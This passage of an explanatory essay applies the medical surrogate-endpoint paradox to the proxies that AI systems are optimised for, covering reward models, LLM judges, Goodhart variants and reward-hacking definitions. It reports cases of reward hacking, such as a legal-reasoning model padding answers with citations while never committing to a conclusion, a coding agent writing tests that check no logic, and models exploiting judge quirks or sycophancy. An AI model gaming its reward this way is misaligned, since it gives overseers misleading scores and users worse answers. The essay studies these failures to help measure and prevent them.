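Real data points scatter around any line, so the next trial has some chance of a reversal. In 2015, Michael Elliott and colleagues proposed a way to estimate that chance. They assume that the effects in different trials follow a multivariate normal distribution, fit it to the completed trials, and calculate the chance that the effect on Y is negative given what is known about S.

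A simplified version shows how the calculation behaves. Let the true effects on S and Y each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across trials, with correlation r. If a new treatment's effect on S is d, its effect on Y has mean rd and standard deviation √(1 − r²), so

P(effect on Y < 0) = Φ(−rd / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.8 and d = 1, the chance of harm is 9 percent. With r = 0.5 it is 28 percent, for the same gain in the surrogate.

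Reversing the calculation shows how large a gain in S would make harm unlikely. Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse introduced this quantity in 2006 as the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on S that predicts a worthwhile effect on Y. If the only requirement is a chance of harm of at most 2.5 percent, the threshold in the simplified version is a gain of 1.5 standard deviations when r = 0.8 and 3.4 when r = 0.5. When the trial-level relation is weak, nearly every treatment we are likely to see would therefore fall short of the threshold, which seems right.

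These methods need more than one trial, but no fixed number makes them safe. Baker (2008), in *Two simple approaches for validating a binary surrogate endpoint*, used two collections of ten randomised trials each. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* recommends prediction intervals, which give the range in which the gap between the effects on Y and S should fall in a new, similar trial. Their width gives some idea of how much extra trials help. If the completed trials are large and the true gap varies between them with standard deviation τ, a 95 percent interval extends about 5.0τ either side of the average with three trials, 2.4τ with ten and 2.1τ with twenty-five. Three trials therefore provide very little information. Beyond about ten, more trials narrow the interval only slightly, because the remaining width reflects real variation between trials.

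All of this assumes that the new trial is like the earlier ones, which may not be true for a new class of drug. A plot of statin trials would have wrongly predicted that hormone replacement therapy prevents heart attacks, because it also lowers cholesterol.

### A new study without the true outcome

Often there is one good earlier study, call it Study A, and a new Study B that has measured only S. If the relation between S and Y were identical in both, the analyst could simply apply Study A's curves to Study B's patients. Hsiao and colleagues ask how different the relation would have to be before the predicted benefit turned into harm. Their procedure runs as follows:

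1. From Study A, estimate the mean of Y at each value of S, separately for the treated and control arms. This gives two curves.
2. Generate a random pair of new curves that deviate from the originals by a controlled amount.
3. Apply the new treated curve to the S values of Study B's treated patients and the new control curve to those of its control patients. The difference between the two averages is a possible effect on Y in Study B.
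4. Repeat many times, for example 500, and collect the possible effects.

The resilience probability is the share of these effects below zero. The name is easy to misread because a large value signals danger, and the paper's discussion at one point mistakenly treats a low value as the warning. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the same effects, such as the tenth, and a positive bound is reassuring. The resilience set contains all the settings for the size and shape of the deviations that keep the bound at or above zero.

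Hsiao and colleagues applied the method to two trials that compared three HIV drugs with two. Study A had 830 patients and Study B had 352. The surrogate was the change in CD4 immune cell count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. Study B's data did not include the outcome. The resilience probability was 0.014, with a standard error of about the same size, and the tenth-percentile bound was 0.41. The risk of reversal appears low by both measures.

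How reassuring this result is depends on the size of the deviations, which the researchers set by hand. In their version, a parameter σ² governs how far the new curves stray, and the spread of the possible effects is proportional to σ. Raising σ² from their value of 1.25 to 5 would double that spread and raise the probability from 1.4 percent to about 14 percent. A second parameter, θ, governs how smoothly the curves stray. Slow drifts are more dangerous because short wiggles tend to cancel out across patients. With both parameters at 5, the bound turns negative. One earlier study cannot show which settings are realistic, so the 1.4 percent figure depends on an assumption, much like the results of a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding. It also does not show whether a lower viral load means a longer life.

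Instead of setting parameters by hand, Hsiao and Parast estimate from several earlier studies how much the curves vary. In simulations with ten earlier studies and flexible curves, their average estimates of the probability of a reversal were close to the true values, for example 0.757 where the true value was 0.770, and 0.034 where it was 0.029. Straight lines were much less accurate in one setting, giving 0.838 where the true probability was 0.078 and flexible curves gave 0.082. The method of Elliott and colleagues gave 0.375 in that setting, but Hsiao and Parast warn that the simulations violate its assumptions and that the comparison is only illustrative.

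Their test on real data is much less convincing. They used a comparison of two schizophrenia drugs, with a short symptom scale as the surrogate for a longer one, and treated the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study. They held out two of these studies. In one, the drug had appeared to improve the short scale and worsen the long one, and the method gave a resilience probability of 0.15. In the other, both scales had improved, and the method gave 0.02. Hsiao and Parast conclude that the method distinguished the two studies, but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, far larger than the difference between the estimates. An analyst who saw 0.15 without knowing the outcome might well have relied on the surrogate.

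A more cautious approach comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. Let Δ_S and Δ_Y be the treatment's effects on one patient's surrogate and outcome. In the simplest case, one predicts Δ_Y as b times Δ_S. Compared with ignoring the surrogate, this reduces the mean squared error by

2b E[Δ_S Δ_Y] − b² E[Δ_S²].

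A negative E[Δ_S Δ_Y] means that the surrogate is more misleading than informative. No trial can reveal this value, because it depends on how each patient's results with treatment relate to the same patient's results without it. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the b that performs best in the worst case they consider compatible with the data. If E[Δ_S Δ_Y] could be either positive or negative, every nonzero b makes predictions worse in some case, so the method sets b to zero, effectively discarding the surrogate. As a result, it predicts less well when the surrogate was in fact sound.

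Their method can also extend a result to a new population where researchers know only baseline characteristics such as age. It reweights the original trial's patients to match the new population and assumes that patients with the same characteristics would respond alike in both. They illustrated the method with 18-month change in kidney function as a surrogate for two-year change, which is an easy test because the two measure the same thing six months apart.

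Reweighting can correct for a different mix of recorded characteristics but not for a different treatment. The other methods have similar limits. Each takes something from earlier studies as given, whether the curves, how much they vary, or the responses of a certain kind of patient. Conditions that held in those studies may fail for a new drug or in a new population. If the new drug harms patients through a path that no earlier drug had, the harm will not show up in the earlier data or in a trial that measures only S.

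If researchers measure Y in even a random sample of the new study's patients, they can estimate the treatment's effect on Y without assuming that the old relation between S and Y still holds. Prediction-powered inference predicts Y for every patient from S, then corrects the average prediction by the average error among the patients whose Y is known. Researchers do this separately in each arm and compare the results. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise, because the prediction errors vary more, but does not bias it. Audits of AI judges can use the same correction.

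## Applying the analysis to proxies that AI systems are optimised for

In the same 2013 discussion of VanderWeele's article, Pearl pointed out that calling something a surrogate encourages people to look for new treatments that control it directly. These treatments may not affect the outcome as the original ones did, so Pearl wanted a surrogate to remain valid under them. VanderWeele replied that a surrogate can be useful without meeting this requirement. For example, a hospital comparing two doses of a familiar drug does not need a surrogate that would be valid for drugs not yet invented. AI developers usually do need a proxy that remains valid under new ways of improving it, because they train and select their systems to score well on it.

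Pearl's concern resembles Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under either version the proxy only has to become useless, whereas the surrogate paradox requires the true outcome to get worse.

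### Translating the terms

Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from an automated evaluator. The evaluator may be a reward model, trained on people's choices between responses, or a judge, another language model that grades responses. In this setting, prompts correspond to patients, and the treatment A is a training run or a selection step such as best-of-n, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The surrogate S is the score, and the true outcome Y is the quality the developers want, such as accuracy.

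A score does not cause quality, since editing the number a judge gave would leave the response unchanged. In Pearl's model β is therefore zero, so Chen and colleagues' causal version of the paradox cannot occur and only VanderWeele's association version applies. At best the score is a proxy-mediator, meaning that it measures features that training changes and that make the response good. Training can raise the score without improving those features.

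Unlike doctors, developers can observe both potential outcomes, because the old and new versions of a model can answer the same prompt. If they pay for quality labels on both answers, they can see on which prompts the score rose while quality fell.

### Beyond the tested range

Optimising a proxy can worsen the true outcome even if the two were perfectly correlated before training. Suppose an evaluator rewards the amount of detail in a response, S, and the response's quality, Y, depends only on S. Before training, half the model's responses have S = 0 and Y = 0, and the other half have S = 1 and Y = 1. Training adds 1 to every S, so half the responses now have S = 1 and half have S = 2, a level that never occurred before. At S = 2, the excessive detail lowers Y to −1. Mean S rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and mean Y falls from 0.5 to 0.

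This training has no direct effect on Y, nothing confounds S and Y, and distributional monotonicity holds because training raises S for every response. But the condition that Y never falls as S rises fails, and the old model's responses show no sign of this. Asking whether the treatment raises S where S matters would reveal the failure only if someone thought to ask about levels of S that no response had yet reached. Labelling Y for a few of the new model's responses would reveal it immediately, because the correlation between S and Y among those responses is −1.

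*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in which the bad responses exist before training but are rare. It models training as multiplying the probability of each response by e^(kS), where k is the strength of optimisation, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applying this model to the example above shows that a high correlation doesn't rule out the problem. Suppose one in a thousand of the old model's responses already has S = 2 and Y = −1, and the rest are split evenly as before. The correlation between S and Y is 0.98, and a sample of a hundred labelled responses would contain no bad ones nine times out of ten. Weak optimisation (k = 3) raises mean quality from 0.50 to 0.88. Strong optimisation (k = 10) lowers it to −0.96, because it makes nearly all the responses bad.

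Dandapanthula and colleagues propose choosing more carefully which responses people label before training starts. In a stylised model where the judge overrates a set of rare bad responses, halving the frequency of those responses doubles the number of labels needed if the labelled responses come from the old model's ordinary output. The number no longer depends on rarity if they are sampled from an "envelope" that gives extra weight to responses the optimised model might produce. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced the problem, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the true reward is not too far from the judge's, which the researchers acknowledge one usually cannot verify.

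Rare failures matter more here than in medicine because optimisation tries many treatments and keeps the one with the highest S. Suppose 99 of 100 possible changes to a model raise S by at most 1 and improve Y, while the last raises S by 3 through a flaw in the judge and worsens Y. A developer who picks the change with the highest score will always pick the harmful one, whereas a random pick would be harmful one time in a hundred. The conditions that rule out the paradox therefore have to hold for every treatment the search selects, not just for most treatments. An estimate of the chance of reversal based on earlier treatments is also too low if the next treatment is chosen for its high S.

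### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimisation. They distinguish four variants but do not relate them to the surrogate paradox, so the comparison here is not theirs.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so picking cases with a high proxy also favours cases where the noise happens to be high. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average on the goal. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it never produces the paradox by itself, because the goal still improves, though by less than the proxy.

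The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where the old relationship no longer holds. The example about too much detail is one case. VanderWeele's three-level example also involves a nonlinear relation, but it is not extremal because its reversal happens entirely within the observed range.

In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. The simplest case is metric manipulation, such as a teacher changing pupils' grades without teaching them anything. This corresponds to a surrogate that only shares causes with the outcome, so raising it does not change the outcome. The outcome gets worse only if the surrogate is itself harmful, as with Pearl's second drug, or if the treatment does harm in some other way.

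The comparison fails most clearly when an intervention harms the outcome by a path that doesn't go through the proxy. Pearl's toxic drug lowered the outcome Y, but the slope of Y on the surrogate S stayed at 0.5 within each arm. Someone checking whether the relationship had collapsed within the treated group would have seen nothing wrong.

The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The medical analysis has no equivalent, because a drug has no goals. Training a model on a judge's score is closer to the adversarial case, whether or not we regard the model as having goals, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits quirks of the judge that played no part in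 earlier data.

Other writers use the labels differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines the extremal variant as the case where further optimisation makes the true objective worse, so harm is part of the definition. Its example is a coding agent that maximises test coverage by writing tests that run the code but don't check its logic.

### Definitions that include harm

The definition in AI research closest to the surrogate paradox is the definition of reward hacking by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025). A policy is a system's way of choosing its actions or responses. The definition requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy yields a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy had. This is VanderWeele's version of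 the paradox with the switch between policies as the treatment, except that it concerns only the policy that optimises the proxy and not any treatment that happens to raise it. The match depends on the correlation, which an earlier definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues does not require. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises it, that definition requires only that optimising an imperfect proxy reduce the true reward.

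In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) instead study what happens as optimisation becomes stronger. They model this by keeping only the cases whose proxy value exceeds a threshold and raising that threshold without limit.

| Case | Correlation of goal and proxy above the threshold | Mean of the goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
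| Benign | Shrinks to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

If the goal and the proxy's error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between the proxy and the goal disappears among the highest proxy scores, but the goal keeps rising as the proxy score increases. A weakening correlation therefore doesn't prove that optimising the proxy is harmful.

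Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, and errors tend to be largest where the goal is smallest. With a shape parameter of 4 and a scale of 1 in their formula, the goal averages 1 across all cases and has a correlation of 0.65 with the proxy. Keeping only the top 1 in 85 cases by proxy raises the goal's average to about 3.6, but the average falls to 1.1 for the top 1 in 890 and to 0.04 for the top 1 in 3,400. Each threshold is a different treatment, so the same proxy is a consistent surrogate under mild selection but produces the paradox under severe selection.

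Definitions of "strong" differ. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the strong regime as one where further optimisation reduces the expected goal. That would include the fall from 3.6 to 1.1, even though 1.1 is still slightly better than no selection. The fall matters to a developer deciding whether to stop training, but a decision about whether to release the model instead of its predecessor depends on the comparison with the starting point.

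A talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, argued that a surrogate used for optimisation should be judged by "matching", meaning whether each proposed improvement in the surrogate still improves the target, rather than by correlation. The talk used the Watt governor, a device that adjusts the supply of steam to an engine to match demand, as its model. The examples with correlations of 0.65 and 0.98 support the argument, but correlation can still be informative. When goal and proxy are jointly normal, a positive correlation ensures that selecting on the proxy helps at every threshold. Developers seldom know that the two are jointly normal, and they can check for matching only by measuring the target, Y, as optimisation proceeds.

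### Weak and biased judges

Experiments on language models show many weak or biased proxies, but fewer for which improving the proxy worsens the true outcome. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use the term "surrogate paradox" in *Causal Judge Evaluation* and cite VanderWeele's 2013 article. Most AI researchers describe the same structure in other terms. Laidlaw et al. and Dandapanthula et al. use "reward hacking", and Majka and El-Mhamdi use "Goodhart's law".

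Landesberg and Narayan compared five configurations of Llama models, one of them deliberately unhelpful, on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, judged the responses. Scores from the larger GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, served as the true outcome. They used the base configuration to learn how judge scores translate into GPT-5 scores, then tested whether the translation was right on average for each of the other configurations.

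The translation was right for three of the four configurations, but it overestimated the quality of the unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the translation has no average error on the base configuration, the true change in quality equals the change in translated score minus the average overestimate on the new configuration. An overestimate of 0.31 could therefore make a loss look like a gain of up to 0.31. That did not happen here, because the unhelpful configuration still ranked last. Even the raw judge scores put 90.9 percent of pairs of configurations in the right order, and translation with an adjustment for response length raised this to 94.4 percent. The paper warns that uncalibrated scores can invert rankings, but its main experiment shows a serious error in the estimated level of quality, not a surrogate paradox. The experiment also used another model's opinion as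 the true outcome, so it cannot show whether people would have agreed.

A judge can also be too weak to help much. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested best-of-4 selection on 5,000 Arena prompts, with GPT-5 as the judge and stored quality scores as the reference. Judge and reference scores correlated at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so the prompt is a common cause of both scores. Best-of-4 selection cannot benefit from that part of the correlation, because all four candidates answer the same prompt.

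Selecting by the judge's score improved on random choice, but achieved only 21.0 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved (95 percent confidence interval 18.9 to 23.3). The gain was small partly because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. In a separate best-of-2 test, having the judge compare the two responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Landesberg examined a single round of selection with a fixed judge, so the results do not show what would happen if developers trained a model against that judge.

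Training sometimes raises a proxy without improving the outcome. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model learned to write longer answers with more citations and jargon while never committing to a conclusion. On 84 held-out cases, its proxy score rose but its correctness did not. The proxy rewarded surface features and did not penalise abstaining, and the paper proves that never committing is the optimal policy under such a proxy. This resembles the case of the Alzheimer's drug that cleared plaque without helping patients.

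### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the outcome did get worse. Reward models often favour long responses regardless of quality, so developers subtract a penalty for length. The researchers trained a small Llama model against a reward model for 600 steps, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every hundred tokens (words or parts of words). They did four runs at each setting.

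As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less predictive of whether its answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither TriviaQA accuracy nor confidence, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

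If the penalty is the treatment, brevity the surrogate and factual accuracy the outcome, the treatment improved the surrogate and worsened the outcome. Whether this is the surrogate paradox depends on whether shorter responses were more accurate to begin with, and the main results do not establish that. The three questions still help to sort out what may have happened:

1. *Could the penalty harm accuracy by a path other than brevity?* Lamparth and colleagues think so. Penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models favour confident answers, so training moved towards confidence instead of length. But shorter answers may also be less accurate in themselves, for example because they leave less room for reasoning. Separating the two would require shortening answers by some means that did not also reward confidence.
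2. *Could common causes explain why brevity seemed good?* Easy questions may get answers that are both short and correct. Brevity would then go with accuracy across questions even if cutting any particular answer made it worse.
3. *Could the penalty shorten responses where length matters most?* A penalty per token takes most from the longest responses, and some of those may be long because the question needs it. An average fall of 34 tokens doesn't show where the cuts came. Comparing accuracy before and after, separately for questions that used to get short and long answers, would.

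A correction that appears to work can have similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing length bias and found that, on one benchmark, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter responses, and three had a stronger length bias than before. As in the best-of-4 study, selection depends on comparing responses to the same prompt, which the pooled figure does not measure.

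They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every response in the set. The proof keeps the test set, the reward model and the correction the same and varies only the model that developers start training from. The test results are then identical, but the trained models turn out differently. Developers can distinguish the outcomes by measuring true reward, and other features such as confidence and sycophancy, on the responses of models trained with and without the correction. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included all of this evidence.
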